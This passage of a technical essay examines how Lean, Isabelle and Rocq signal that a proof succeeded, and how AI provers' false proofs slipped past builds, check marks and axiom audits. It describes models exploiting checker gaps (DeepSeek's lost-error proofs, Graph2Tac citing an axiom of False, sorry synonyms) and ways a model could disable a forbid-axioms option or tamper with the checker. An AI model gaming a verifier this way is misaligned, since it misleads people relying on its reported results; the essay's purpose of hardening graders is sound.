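Less than five months after Commelin's thread, Lean added an explicit sign that a proof had succeeded. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.19.0 (2025-05-01)* (2025), a theorem with no errors and no `sorry` gets two blue check marks beside it and a "Goals accomplished!" message. DeepSeek's Lean 4.9.0 was too old to have these features. The marks apply only to theorems and to examples that state a proposition, so `g`, a definition, should not have received any, but few users would notice their absence because they don't expect marks on definitions.

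The same release let Lean elaborate proofs in parallel with each other and with other work. This is faster, but "no errors" may now mean only that Lean hasn't reached the faulty step. The current Lean Language Reference states that the check marks mean the kernel has accepted a proof, and it lists proofs still being checked in the background among the things they protect against.

That is a stronger promise than the one in the 2025 release notes, which mention only the absence of errors and of `sorry`. The two definitions agree as long as every failure leaves an error or a `sorry` that Lean can detect. If a failure leaves neither, a mark based on their absence could appear without the kernel's approval, so it is risky to use the mark as the only evidence that a machine-written proof is correct.

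The change to parallel work caused some problems. Linters, small programs that check a file for likely mistakes, stopped finding error messages they relied on, and the developers had to fix this. The marks also failed, though harmlessly. Berman (2025), in *Goals accomplished diagnostics in 4.20*, reported that a pre-release version showed no marks for a correct proof of 2 = 2. An unrelated change had accidentally broken the marks, which were later fixed.

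A more lasting limitation is that the marks cover only one theorem, so they still appear if that theorem cites a lemma whose proof is a `sorry`.

### What a pipeline receives

AI pipelines seldom use an editor. Many use the REPL, which has two modes. In command mode, it takes Lean code, possibly a whole file, and returns the messages. In tactic mode, it runs one tactic at a time and returns the remaining goals, which suits a prover that searches for a proof step by step.

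Poiroux recalled in Jiang's thread that developers had recently fixed bugs in tactic mode that let wrong proofs through, including proofs that wrongly used a theorem to prove itself. Afterward, tactic mode no longer relied on the goal list alone. Eric Wieser proposed testing it with a proof of 1 = 0 that hides `apply?` inside a local helper and then cites the helper. No goals remained, but the REPL classified the proof as incomplete because the term still contained an unknown.

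Leni Aniva, who works on Pantograph, a tool that lets AI agents run Lean tactics, objected that unknowns are normal in the middle of a proof. Poiroux replied that this proof was supposed to be finished. Testing for unknowns is sensible, but it wouldn't have caught the `bound` proofs, because `positivity` had set b to 0 by the last line and no unknowns were left. Finding the mismatch requires comparing the types, which the kernel does.

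Command mode had no such test. It roughly mirrored the editor, and Poiroux admitted that people had used it believing it type-checked the proof. It would return an error only if Lean logged one, as Lean did for Gittis's model.

Pantograph is stricter because it rejects a tactic as soon as the tactic produces a `sorry` or an unsafe definition (one that Lean exempts from its usual safety checks), and it checks again at the end of the proof. But the model has to submit its tactics one at a time, and DeepSeek's model wrote complete files, which somebody would first have to break into steps. Aniva also warned against giving a model access to the part of Pantograph that processes whole files, because the model could then add its own axioms.

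A build check also uses Lean's messages, but only after Lean has processed the file. Errors make the build fail, but warnings do so only if `--wfail` is set. Because `sorry` produces a warning, a script that looks only at the exit code of an ordinary `lake build` accepts a theorem whose entire proof is `sorry`. The Lean Language Reference treats a build as equivalent to the check marks only if it succeeds without errors or warnings.

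Builds also fail for non-mathematical reasons. While reading one of DeepSeek's miniF2F proofs, Xu had disabled the line that lifts Lean's limit on computation. The next build stopped at that file with exit code 1, although the proof was correct. In training, such a failure withholds a reward the model should have received. A false success is worse because it trains the model to repeat whatever got the incorrect proof accepted.

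### Should a tactic throw an exception or leave a message?

On May 1, 2025, Aniva argued in Jiang's thread that tactics should signal failure by throwing exceptions and never rely on messages. A program can ignore a message, which is only text in a log, but an exception interrupts the program that called the tactic and forces it to handle the failure.

Aaron Liu thought that most tactics already did this. When one tactic calls another and the second one fails, the exception passes up to the first. Aniva's counterexample was `ring_nf`, which simplifies algebraic expressions and could return normally without making any progress. Liu could not reproduce this at first, but later found that `ring_nf` did not even leave a message.

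Aniva's rule is a good one for tools that call tactics one at a time. It would also have stopped DeepSeek's proofs, because `apply?` would have failed openly when it found no lemma to finish the goal. But it would not have stopped the 99.83% prover, because `bound` and `positivity` each closed their goals and returned normally.

Exceptions cannot replace messages altogether either. If nothing caught them, one mistake in a file with fifty theorems would keep the user from seeing the results for the other forty-nine. Lean therefore catches the exception, logs a message and continues. In the DeepSeek case, the exception worked as intended, but the message was lost.

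Lean recovers from some errors by default, but an agent's developer can request stricter behaviour. Lean's documentation for people who write tactics describes an error-recovery flag. With the flag on, `cases`, which splits a proof into cases, uses `sorry` to close any the user hasn't solved, so that work on the rest can continue. Turning the flag off helps with combinations such as "try this tactic, and if it fails try that one", where a `sorry` would make the first attempt look like a success. A program that runs a block of tactics can also tell Lean not to capture exceptions, which also turns unsolved goals into exceptions.

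Error recovery is hard to program correctly. Until Lean 4.20.0, the command `all_goals`, which runs a tactic on every open goal, relied on failing tactics to leave the proof in a reasonable state, and some didn't. According to the Lean Language Reference, Lean now undoes the failed attempt and closes that goal with `sorry`.

Much of the quarrel over `apply?` was about the same choice between convenience and strictness. Wieser pointed out that closing the goal prevents both the "unsolved goals" error and a warning that `apply?` does nothing. Patrick Massot was willing to accept a stricter option for agents if they had to switch it on. In the end people lost very little, because `apply?` still closes the goal. Since 4.20.0, it does so with a `sorry` that no longer hides other errors.

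Aniva proposed going further with an option, `forbid_new_axioms`, that a user could set at the top of a file to rule out `sorry` and new axioms, much as Rust programmers can forbid unsafe code. Carneiro pointed out that this would work only until the model learned to set the option to `false`. I do not see a good answer to that objection, which also applies to Massot's option if the model writes the whole file.

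### Which check reports which failure

Nobody ran every check on every failure, so some entries in the table are inferred from what the check reads. A dash means that nobody reported a result for that combination and that none can be inferred from how the check works.

| Failure | Goal display | Editor messages | Blue check marks | REPL, command mode | Build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel rejects the finished proof (`bound`) | "No goals" | Error at the theorem's name | None | Error | Fails |
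| `apply` loses a placeholder | "No goals" | Error | None | Error | Fails |
| Overlapping syntax hides a type error | – | `sorry` warning only | None | `sorry` warning only | Passes; fails with `--wfail` |
| `sorry` warning beyond the 500-message limit | "No goals" | Warning not underlined | None | `sorry` warning | Passes; fails with `--wfail` |
| Kernel still checking a bad proof | "No goals" | Nothing yet | None yet | – | Waits, then fails |
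| Lean loses the error and the warning (`apply?`, 4.9.0) | "No goals" | Nothing | Did not exist yet | Nothing | Passes, even with `--wfail` |
| `partial` definition (4.19.0) | – | Nothing | Not used for definitions | Nothing | Passes, even with `--wfail` |
| `sorry` in an imported lemma | "No goals" | Nothing at this theorem | Shown | Nothing at this theorem | No warning for this theorem |
| Valid proof, marks broken (4.20 pre-release) | "No goals" | Nothing | Wrongly missing | Nothing | Passes |

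## Do Isabelle and Rocq have the same gaps between interactive and batch checking?

In Isabelle and Rocq, as in Lean, users can continue past an unproved theorem, and the editor may not flag later theorems that depend on it. The batch builds differ more. By default, Isabelle's build fails on a placeholder for a missing proof, Lean's prints a warning, and Rocq's accepts the unproved theorem as an axiom.

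### Isabelle's goals are already theorems

Lean's kernel checks a proof term after the tactics have built it, whereas Isabelle's kernel is involved from the first step. A theorem in Isabelle is a value of a protected data type, and only the kernel's functions, which apply the rules of the logic, can create one. A half-finished proof is itself a theorem, namely that the remaining goals imply the original statement. A tactic derives a new theorem with different goals, and when no goals remain, the theorem is the original statement.

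This rules out the trick behind the 99.83% score Gittis reported, in which Lean tactics gave an unknown number b two different values. In Isabelle, the goals 2 < b and b ≤ 2 would belong to a single theorem, so setting b to 3 in one would turn the other into 3 ≤ 2, which can't be proved.

Isabelle's gap is in the editor, usually Isabelle/jEdit, which checks the document continuously while the user types. It can process a lemma's statement, start checking the proof as a separate task and go on to the next lemma. Later proofs may therefore cite the lemma before its proof has been checked. If that proof fails, the editor marks the error there, but the theorems that cite the lemma still look correct. The batch command, `isabelle build`, waits for all these separate proof tasks to finish and fails if any of them fails.

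### What happens to a `sorry` in Isabelle

Suppose a user leaves this false lemma unproved and then cites it in the proof of another theorem, `six`:

```
lemma five: "2 + 2 = (5::nat)"
  sorry
```

Isabelle implements `sorry` with an oracle, a procedure that can create a theorem without applying the rules of the logic. Isabelle records the use of an oracle with the resulting theorem and with anything derived from it. In an early version of the source code, the oracle takes a proposition and returns it as a theorem if the option `quick_and_dirty` is on. Otherwise it stops with the error "Proof may be skipped in quick_and_dirty mode only!"

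The editor allows `sorry` regardless of that option, highlighting the placeholder at `five` and showing nothing unusual at `six`. In a batch build the option is off by default, so `isabelle build` reports an error at `five` and fails. If somebody turns it on, the build succeeds, and one has to run `thm_oracles six` to find the problem. This command prints the oracles that `six` depends on, including those it uses only through other theorems.

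Another option, `skip_proofs`, makes Isabelle treat every proof as if it were a `sorry`. Makarius Wenzel, Isabelle's main developer, wrote in an old mailing-list message that users can set it for a whole session, for particular theories, or on the command line with `isabelle build -o skip_proofs`. A build can therefore succeed without checking the proofs, even if `sorry` appears nowhere in the files. Anyone who receives only the files and a report of success also needs to know which options the build used.

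`quick_and_dirty` can also cause a complete proof to be flagged as skipped. One user defined a function that returns 0 for every input, wrote a complete proof that its values at 5 and 7 are equal, and added a test for skipped proofs. The test found nothing in the editor but raised an exception in the build. With the option on, Isabelle had skipped some of its own internal proofs about the function, so the theorem depended on a placeholder the user had not written.

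The final build should therefore run with both options off. Even then, a user can declare `False` as an axiom in Isabelle too, and the build accepts it. `thm_oracles` lists only oracles, so it doesn't reveal that a theorem rests on this axiom.

### Rocq turns an unfinished lemma into an axiom

Rocq works more like Lean. Tactics build a proof term, and the kernel checks it when the user closes the proof with `Qed`. This is the kind of closing word that Lean 4 lacks, and it gives users a definite place to look for the kernel's verdict. If the proof still has holes, `Qed` fails with an error about saving an incomplete proof. To move on anyway, the user writes `Admitted`, which gives up the proof and declares the goal an axiom, according to Coq's *Proof handling*, a chapter of an older manual:

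```
Lemma five : 2 + 2 = 5.
Proof.
Admitted.
```

Neither the editor nor the batch compiler treats this as an error. `rocq compile` writes the compiled `.vo` file and exits normally. A theorem `six` that cites `five` also compiles.

The missing proof appears when the user runs `Print Assumptions six`. This command lists the axioms and other assumptions a theorem depends on, according to Coq's *Vernacular commands*. The entry is `five : 2 + 2 = 5`, because Rocq has created an axiom with the lemma's name and statement. Lean uses the same axiom, `sorryAx`, for every placeholder, so a script can search for that name, whereas a script for Rocq has to check every listed assumption against a set of allowed axioms.

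### Delayed checks in the Rocq editor

RocqIDE, Rocq's own editor, can delegate proofs to worker processes. The main process skips the proof, colours its `Qed` in a lighter shade and continues with the rest of the file. According to the Rocq Prover manual's chapter on parallel processing, the worker eventually returns a proof object, but the main process's kernel doesn't check it until the user clicks the "Fully check the document" button.

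The manual warns that some kernel errors, namely universe inconsistencies, appear late for this reason. Rocq has universe levels like Lean's, but by default it keeps one set of constraints for all the levels in a development. One proof may require level u to be below level v, while another requires v to be below u. The contradiction appears only when Rocq combines these constraints, so workers that check the proofs separately cannot find it.

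By default, Rocq's interactive program, `rocq repl`, recovers from an error and continues with the next command. A script that feeds it proofs and reads only its exit code can therefore miss a failure. Turning on the `Coqtop Exit On Error` setting makes the program exit with status 1 at an error instead.

### Compiling without the proofs

Large Rocq developments take a long time to compile, so Rocq can also compile statements without their proofs. The Rocq Prover manual's chapter on commands describes how. Suppose `five` is in the file bar.v with a wrong proof that ends in `Qed`, and `six` is in foo.v, which imports bar.v:

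1. `rocq compile -vos bar.v` skips the wrong proof and writes bar.vos, which contains the statement of `five`.
2. `rocq compile -vok foo.v` loads bar.vos, checks the proofs in foo.v and writes foo.vok, an empty file that serves only as a sign of success.
3. `rocq compile -vok bar.v` checks the proof of `five` and fails.

Steps 2 and 3 are independent, so Rocq can run them in parallel. But foo.vok can then exist even when `five` has no valid proof. A build script that checks only for the last file's .vok file would pass the project.

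Even a complete set of .vok files is not quite equivalent to a full check, because Rocq collects fewer universe constraints in this mode. The manual recommends using the mode only during development and compiling ordinary .vo files at the end.

`rocqchk`, formerly `coqchk`, is a separate program that reads .vo files and type-checks their contents, including the libraries they depend on. It runs no tactics, so malicious tactic code cannot tamper with it. It doesn't treat axioms as errors, so it accepts `five` and `six`. With the option `-o`, it prints all the assumptions it found. Users can save time by telling it to trust a library it has already checked. According to the manual, this is less secure because an attacker could replace the library between the two runs.

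### How often has Rocq itself been wrong?

The Rocq project keeps a public list of critical bugs in stable releases since version 8.0 (2004). Debian's copy, *critical-bugs.md*, packaged with version 8.20 (2024), has 55 entries in its main lists, or just under three a year. Of these, 49 are fixed and 6 are still open. Not all of them let a user prove something false in practice. Some need a specially crafted file, a few affect only the checker, and several concern libraries whose axioms conflict.

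The largest group, with 19 entries, concerns the code that the kernel uses to compute. Rocq can translate a term into bytecode or machine code to evaluate it faster, and mistakes in this translation can make the kernel treat different things as equal. In one version, the names `α` and `__U03b1_` became identical, which was enough to make the kernel treat True and False as equal. `rocqchk` has neither of these fast evaluators, which is the main reason 27 of the 55 entries list it as unaffected.

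Two Rocq bugs are directly relevant to the difference between interactive and batch checking. From version 8.5 to 8.10, Rocq could discard universe constraints from a delayed proof in certain sections of a file. According to Rocq's bug list, this was unlikely in interactive mode and did not happen in batch mode. In an older bug, Rocq generated certain constraints between modules but did not store them in the compiled .vo file, so a later file could import the module without them. Enrico Tassi found this bug by running the checker on the Mathematical Components library, and according to the list, somebody could have exploited it by mistake.

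Three entries concern `Print Assumptions`. Rocq lets users turn off universe checking, which makes it possible to prove False. The command is supposed to report that the check was off, but sometimes doesn't when modules are involved. VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking* describes a case that still affected version 9.2.0. A module proves False with the check off and passes the result on through a parameter that Rocq copies into place. `Print Assumptions` then reports that the final proof depends on no assumptions. `rocqchk` rejects the file, as it does in the other two cases. A reply in *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct*, a 2025 discussion on the Rocq forum, calls `rocqchk` the safer option.

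The output of `Print Assumptions` also looks clean when the kernel itself has a bug. OSV's *CVE-2026-72703* describes a bug in the termination check for recursive definitions. The bug, introduced in version 8.20 and fixed in 9.2.0, allowed a term equal to its own successor, and hence a proof of False without axioms or unsafe settings. OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* describes a case in which a user turns universe checking off inside a module. When the module ends, Rocq reports that the check is on again, but the kernel still accepts inconsistent universes. No fix existed when the record appeared in August 2026. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72714 rocq* (2026), the Linux distribution Fedora closed its report in October with packages of version 9.3.0.

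Many bugs on the list are rated as unlikely to occur by chance. This is more reassuring for proofs written by mathematicians than for proofs generated by provers trained with reinforcement learning.

### An axiom of False in a benchmark

An AI prover for Rocq had a similar problem more than a year before DeepSeek's, with no bug involved. Blaauwbroek, Olšák and colleagues (2024), in *Graph2Tac*, tested a neural network that suggests tactics and can make use of definitions and lemmas it did not see in training. After running the benchmarks they discovered that three of their test packages contained inconsistent axioms. One package, `tlc`, had this line:

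```
Axiom skip_axiom : False.
```

Library authors use such inconsistent axioms during development, but a prover can cite one to prove any theorem. In one of the three packages, the main version of Graph2Tac used such an axiom to "solve" 192 of the 500 test theorems (38.4%). In the other two, no version used an inconsistent axiom for more than 13 theorems.

A version of the network that could also read the names of definitions used `skip_axiom` only 5 times. The training data may explain this, since it included a package with another axiom of False, `ignore_generator_proofs`. The main version represented a definition by its structure alone, and the two axioms have the same structure, so whatever it had learned about one would have carried over to the other. Someone comparing only the scores on `tlc` would have concluded that names make a prover much worse.

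All 192 proofs were valid given the axiom, so the kernel correctly accepted them. A batch build or a plain run of `rocqchk` would also have accepted them. Searching the generated proofs for `Admitted` would have found nothing, because the axiom was in the library. `Print Assumptions` would have listed `skip_axiom` for every proof. Blaauwbroek and colleagues left the package out of their main comparison and reported the incident in an appendix.

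Jason Rute, a co-author of the Graph2Tac paper, recalled its evaluation problem in Jiang's thread in May 2025 and thought the DeepSeek case "much more crazy". The comparison is fair because Graph2Tac's evaluation lacked a standard check that would have worked, whereas DeepSeek's false proofs left no theorem in the environment for such a check to examine.

### Which gaps are Lean's own?

All three systems check proofs in parallel, so a theorem can be available before its proof has been fully checked. Waiting for a full batch build solves this. Any system that lets users skip proofs also needs to report which ones they skipped, and its developers decide how strict the build should be. Isabelle's default seems the best of the three for machine-written proofs, because an overlooked placeholder makes the build fail even if nobody asks for a report.

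In both Lean and Rocq, a tactic can finish with a proof that the kernel then rejects, because both systems build a term first and check it afterward. Late universe errors are a problem in Rocq but not in Lean. Lean makes universe levels parameters of each theorem, so separate proofs don't add to a shared set of constraints. This rule is also why the stray level in DeepSeek's false proofs was an error.

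Those proofs passed the build because of Lean's design, since a Lean build does not fail on an error if its message is lost. Rocq recovers from errors in the editor, but `rocq compile` stops at the first one and produces no .vo file, so hiding the error message would not make compilation succeed.

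## What does an axiom audit catch, and what does it miss?

An axiom audit, which lists the axioms a theorem depends on, is the usual way to find a `sorry` hidden in another lemma. But the audit doesn't check the proof itself, and its result is reliable only if the record of the environment it reads is accurate.

### From a theorem down to its axioms

In Lean, the command for an axiom audit is `#print axioms`, which calls a function named `collectAxioms`. The function looks up the theorem in the environment and collects every constant (a named definition, theorem or axiom) in its statement and proof term. It then does the same for each of those constants, skipping any it has already visited, until it finds no new ones. Whenever it reaches an axiom, it adds the name to a list.

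Suppose the false theorem `five` from earlier has two others built on top of it:

```
theorem five : 2 + 2 = 5 := sorry
theorem six : 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 + 1 := by rw [five]
theorem seven : 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 5 + 1 + 1 := by rw [six]
#print axioms seven
```

The tactic `rw [five]` replaces 2 + 2 with 5 in the goal. Lean warns about the `sorry` at `five` but gives no warning at `six` or `seven`, whose own proofs are complete. The audit of `seven` goes like this:

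1. The proof term of `seven` contains the constant `six`, along with addition, equality and a few basic lemmas.
2. The proof term of `six` contains `five`.
3. The proof term of `five` contains `sorryAx`.
4. `sorryAx` is an axiom, so it goes on the list.

The other branches reach no axioms, and Lean prints `'seven' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]`. The result would be the same if `five` were in an imported library. The output doesn't show which lemma contains the placeholder, so the user has to run the command on `six` and then on `five` to find it.

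`collectAxioms` follows names but doesn't check types. Lean has a debugging option, `debug.skipKernelTC`, that lets a file add theorems without a kernel check. If someone used it to add a meaningless term as a proof of `False`, and that term referred to no axioms, the audit would report none. A soundness bug in the kernel can have the same effect.

### When does a theorem pass?

In the thread that Jiang started, Jason Rute spelled out what passing the audit should mean. A theorem passes if both of these conditions hold:

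- The theorem is in the environment, so the command prints a result for it and not an error.
- Every axiom in the result is `propext`, `Classical.choice` or `Quot.sound`.

The list may also contain fewer than three axioms, or none. In an example from Lean's manual, the theorem that (P or False) equals P needs `propext`, and a function that adds three to a number needs no axioms.

It is best for the rule to list the three permitted axioms by name. The same chapter of the manual, in an August 2026 edition, lists seven "standard axioms", including `sorryAx`. A script that permitted all seven would accept `five`.

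DeepSeek's missing theorems failed the first condition, which also requires a pipeline to treat any error from `#print axioms` as a failure. An older edition of the Lean Language Reference warned that the command did not work inside a module, a newer kind of Lean file, and advised users to run it from a separate file that imports the module. The current edition has dropped the warning.

Many scripts use a weaker test, such as searching the source text for "sorry" or the axiom report for `sorryAx`. The table compares these tests with checking the axiom report against a list of permitted axioms.

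| What the file contains | Search the text for "sorry" | Search the report for `sorryAx` | List of permitted axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sorry` in an imported lemma | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
| `admit`, a synonym of `sorry` | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
| A new axiom, `cheat : False`, used in the proof | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
| A proof by native evaluation | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
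| A valid proof with "sorry" in a comment | Rejects it | Accepts it | Accepts it |

In the discussion of a better Lean checker, Rute recalled posts by AI developers who were surprised to learn that `sorry` has synonyms, presumably because their model had found one and training had collapsed. A search for forbidden words catches only the ways to cheat that its author thought of beforehand, whereas a list of permitted axioms also rejects axioms that nobody anticipated.

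Allowing only a fixed list of axioms is too strict for some legitimate work. CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems, uses axioms in some of its problem statements, so a grader has to add those to the list. The audit is harder to adapt to a project that plans a long proof by stating its lemmas first and leaving their proofs as `sorry`. A grader would want to accept a theorem that relies on the planned lemmas and reject one with a new gap of its own, but the axiom report shows `sorryAx` for both.

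Projects can also make the audit part of the build. Lean's manual recommends combining it with `#guard_msgs`, a command that compares a message with the text the author expects:

```
/-- info: 'seven' depends on axioms: [sorryAx] -/
#guard_msgs in
#print axioms seven
```

If a library update introduces another axiom, the message changes and Lean reports an error. By default, the expected and actual messages must match except for whitespace, so repairing the proof of `five` would also cause an error.

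### The clean report in Lean 4.19.0

In spring 2025, `#print axioms` could report no axioms at all for a theorem whose proof was a `sorry`. Thomas Zhu came across this while examining DeepSeek's false miniF2F proof on a newer version of Lean, having added the command at the end of the file to find out why the editor showed no warning. Zhu later gave a short example:

```
theorem f : False := by
  have := Type*
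  sorry
#print axioms f
```

As in DeepSeek's proofs, the second line introduces a universe level that the statement doesn't have, but here the `sorry` is ordinary. David Xu ran a similar example on two versions of Lean. Lean 4.18.0 correctly reported `sorryAx`, but a release candidate of 4.19.0 reported that `f` does not depend on any axioms.

The cause was the new parallel processing. So that other commands can use a theorem's statement before its proof is finished, Lean keeps one record of constants for the elaborator and another of those that the kernel has accepted. In this example the finished proof had a universe level that didn't match the statement, so Lean logged an error and did not add `f` to the kernel's record. But `f` stayed in the elaborator's record. According to Zhu, the command then consulted both:

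1. It looked for `f` in the elaborator's record and found it, so it did not print an "unknown constant" error.
2. `collectAxioms` looked for `f` in the kernel's record, did not find it and skipped it without complaint.
3. The list of axioms was still empty, so Lean printed that there were none.

An empty list could therefore mean either that the search found no axioms or that it never started. `collectAxioms` was almost five years old at the time, and the developers had only recently switched it to using the kernel's record.

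The practical danger was small. Lean displayed the error, so a build failed, and any later theorem that cited `f` also failed because the kernel had no record of that name. The reverse happened on Lean 4.9.0, where the build passed and the audit failed. Running both checks would have caught either bug.

Zhu recommended auditing axioms but called the check ad hoc, since a future bug might both hide the error and produce a clean axiom report. The worry is reasonable because a bug had already hidden an error message on Lean 4.9.0. Change 8214 fixed the axiom report.

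### Proofs that trust the compiler

Some proofs are mostly computation. With `decide`, the kernel runs the decision procedure itself, which can take a very long time on large inputs. `native_decide` compiles the procedure to machine code and runs that instead, which is much faster. Lean's manual uses `native_decide` to prove that the whole numbers from 0 to 1,000 add up to 500,500.

The result is then only as reliable as the compiled program. Users have to trust Lean's compiler as well as the kernel, and the compiler is far larger. They also have to trust every declaration by a library author that tells the compiler to run faster code in place of the definition that the kernel uses. For most of these replacements, nobody has proved that the code and the definition agree. In *Using `native_decide` to prove False?*, a thread opened by Rute (2025), Niels Voss counted hundreds of them across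 Lean and thought it very unlikely that all were correct. Robin Arnez, in the same thread, defined a compiler bug as something that lets `native_decide` prove False under otherwise sound conditions.

A replacement can also hide an axiom from the audit. Wieser (2025), in *Axioms used by csimp are not reported*, gave an example, with names changed here:

```
def a := 1
def b := 2
axiom cheat : False
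@[csimp] theorem swap : a = b := cheat.elim
theorem bad : a = 2 := by native_decide
```

The label `@[csimp]` tells the compiler that it may run `b` wherever the source has `a`. It requires a proof that the two are equal, but here the proof comes from an axiom of False. The compiled program therefore computes 2 for `a` and confirms that `a = 2`. When Wieser ran `#print axioms` on the last theorem, the output listed only `Lean.ofReduceBool`, an axiom for compiled results. It omitted the axiom of False because `swap` affects the compiled code but does not appear in the proof term, so `collectAxioms` could not reach the axiom. Kim Morrison suggested banning non-standard axioms in `@[csimp]` lemmas, while Wieser thought a warning would be enough.

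A check against a list of permitted axioms still rejects the theorem, because `Lean.ofReduceBool` isn't on the list. Such a check also guards against an error in `collectAxioms` that the developers fixed with change 8842. According to the Lean Language Reference, the function had not followed axioms mentioned by other axioms, so its report could omit `Lean.trustCompiler`, a second axiom that marks compiled results. A script that looked only for that name might have accepted a native proof.

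The names have since changed. Up to Lean 4.28.0, every native proof used the same general axioms, and the kernel called the compiled code while checking the proof. Breitner (2026), in *Heads up*, announced a different method. The tactic now runs the computation itself, and if the answer is "true", it adds an axiom asserting that one result. Breitner showed the old and new reports for the same theorem, `bv_axiomCheck`:

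```
old: propext, Classical.choice, Lean.ofReduceBool,
     Lean.trustCompiler, Quot.sound
new: propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound,
     bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5
```

The change arrived in March 2026, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.0 (2026-03-27)* (2026), and the developers removed the old machinery in 4.35.0. The current edition of the reference, whose links point to a release candidate of Lean 4.37.0, tells readers to look for axioms with `_native` in their names. The change helps human readers, who can look up an axiom's statement or click on its name to jump to the tactic that added it. In the example with `a` and `b`, they would presumably find an axiom that amounts to 1 = 2. But a script that still searches for `Lean.trustCompiler` no longer detects anything, while checking against a list of the three permitted names works as before.

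Lists of permitted axioms are sometimes a little longer in practice. Hanson (2026) noticed in *Why does the daily Nanoda check allow `Lean.trustCompiler`?* that a daily check of Mathlib permitted the axiom `Lean.trustCompiler`. Hanson reasoned that the check would still catch `native_decide`, since `Lean.ofReduceBool` was not on the list, but wondered why `Lean.trustCompiler` was.

Re-checkers cannot confirm a native result, because they don't have Lean's compiler. In May 2025 Oleg Murk gave the autograder SafeVerify a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 by `native_decide`, and SafeVerify rejected it with an error about an unknown declaration. With the newer method, a re-checker can follow the rest of the proof, but the native result is now an axiom and has no proof to check.

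Some projects allow this because the computation is too large for the kernel, and they would otherwise have no formal proof. The tactic `bv_decide`, which proves facts about fixed-width binary numbers of the kind found in hardware and low-level software, is a fairly safe example. It sends the problem to an external solver, which returns a certificate that compiled Lean code then verifies. Users therefore don't have to trust the solver, as Morrison noted in reply to Breitner. The Lean Language Reference calls such uses generally trustworthy, because the extra code is fixed and the developers have vetted it.

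Mathlib doesn't accept `native_decide`, and an AI pipeline shouldn't either if the model can write its own definitions and replacements, since the model then controls part of the code that everyone has to trust. A project that permits native proofs shouldn't accept every axiom with `_native` in its name, because a model could presumably declare an axiom of False and give it such a name. For moderate computations, `decide +kernel` is safer. It runs the whole computation in the kernel and adds no axiom.

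### Is the report part of what users have to trust?

In the thread Jiang started, Patrick Massot described the 4.19.0 bug as a bug in a "convenience command". On this view, the kernel guarantees that proofs are correct, and `#print axioms` is a quick way to look something up. Massot agreed that the developers should make the command more reliable but saw no connection between the bug and soundness.

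Zhu replied that people treat the command as more than a convenience, since mathematicians and AI companies usually cite its output as evidence when they announce a formal proof. Zhu's examples were the formalisation of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture (a result about sets of numbers with few distinct sums) and the proofs by Google DeepMind's AlphaProof.

Rute wanted an official answer on whether the command belongs to Lean's trusted code, and proposed that a future checker should not rely on it unless the developers held it to the same standard as the kernel. Mario Carneiro, who develops the external checker Lean4Lean, did not want to discourage people from using `collectAxioms`. As far as Carneiro could tell, the function is correct whenever the kernel has built the environment, and the odd results come from malformed environments. But Carneiro had not audited the recent change to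 the kernel's record.

Zhu also proposed a precise standard. Suppose `collectAxioms` returns the axioms A₁, …, Aₙ for a theorem C. Then the statement

A₁ → A₂ → … → Aₙ → C

should be provable without any axioms. In other words, if one turns the listed axioms into assumptions, nothing else should be missing. For `five` the statement would say that 2 + 2 = 5 follows from an axiom that proves anything, which is true. For `f` on Lean 4.19.0 the list was empty, so False itself would have to be provable from nothing. Zhu suggested that Lean could construct this longer theorem automatically and give it to lean4checker, and then nobody would have to take the list on trust.

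I think Zhu and Rute are right that users need to be able to rely on the axiom report. The kernel accepts any axiom that a file declares, so it accepts a proof of False from the axiom `cheat`, and some other program has to reject that proof. Massot's description fits the command as people normally use it, typed at the end of the file being checked. Voss pointed out that Lean code can change even what `#print axioms` does. An untrusted file could therefore print a clean report about itself, so the audit should run somewhere the file's author cannot control.

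### Would an option to forbid axioms help?

Leni Aniva proposed an option, `forbid_new_axioms`, that would put the audit inside the file by making Lean reject any `sorry` or new axiom. Frederick Pu had asked for a similar option the day before, one for choosing which axioms to allow. The idea is appealing for people because they would see an error at the faulty line and wouldn't have to remember to run a report afterwards.

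David Xu had pointed out two days before Carneiro that a model could switch the option off. Xu added that a model might also redefine the three permitted axioms or run operating-system commands to tamper with the checking program.

The developers could make the setting irreversible. Rust's `forbid`, which Aniva had given as the model, prevents later code from allowing what an earlier line has forbidden. An irreversible setting would stop the one-line bypass, but it would not be enough against a file that runs its own code during compilation, because that code could try to change the stored setting or avoid the check altogether.

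The option might not have stopped DeepSeek's proofs either. Those proofs never reached the step where Lean adds a theorem to the environment, so a check at that step would have missed them. If Lean instead enforced the option earlier, by logging an error, the bug might have hidden that error too.

A rule that the model cannot edit is more promising. Wieser (2025), in *Checking axioms with leanchecker*, asked for a flag that would make the re-checker reject all axioms except the standard ones. The person running the check sets such a flag on the command line, so no option in the submitted file can switch it off. The developer GasStationManager replied that SafeVerify already rejected other axioms. Zhu objected that SafeVerify used the same `collectAxioms` that had just failed on 4.19.0, but later withdrew the objection because SafeVerify first replays the stored proofs through the kernel and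 then audits the resulting environment. The kernel had never accepted `f`, so the rebuilt environment would not contain it.

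## Can a valid proof be a proof of the wrong statement?

Yes, a theorem can be in the environment, have a proof that the kernel accepts, and rest only on the three standard axioms, yet not mean what its readers think it means. Sometimes code before the theorem has changed the meaning of its text. In other cases, the person or model who wrote the formal statement accidentally mistranslated the problem.

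### When the plus sign means something else

Here is the code of Rute's two-line example, in which the plus sign stands for multiplication:

```
local instance instNatAdd : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩
theorem foo : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
```

To find out which function the plus sign stands for in `1 + 0`, the elaborator searches for an instance of addition on the natural numbers. There are now two, the library's `instAddNat` and the new `instNatAdd`, and Lean picks the more recent one. Lightly abbreviated, the kernel receives this statement:

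```
@HAdd.hAdd Nat Nat Nat (instHAdd instNatAdd) 1 0 = 0
```

The kernel multiplies and gets 0, so the build produces no error, and lean4checker only repeats the same check. The proof also uses no axioms.

The commands `#check` and `#print` both display `1 + 0 = 0`, because Lean's printer omits instance arguments by default. In a harmless example from Lean's documentation, two hash tables with different hashing instances have different types, but both print as `HashMap Nat Nat`. The `pp.explicit` setting shows the hidden arguments, but a reader of `foo` could easily miss that it has `instNatAdd` instead of the standard `instAddNat`.

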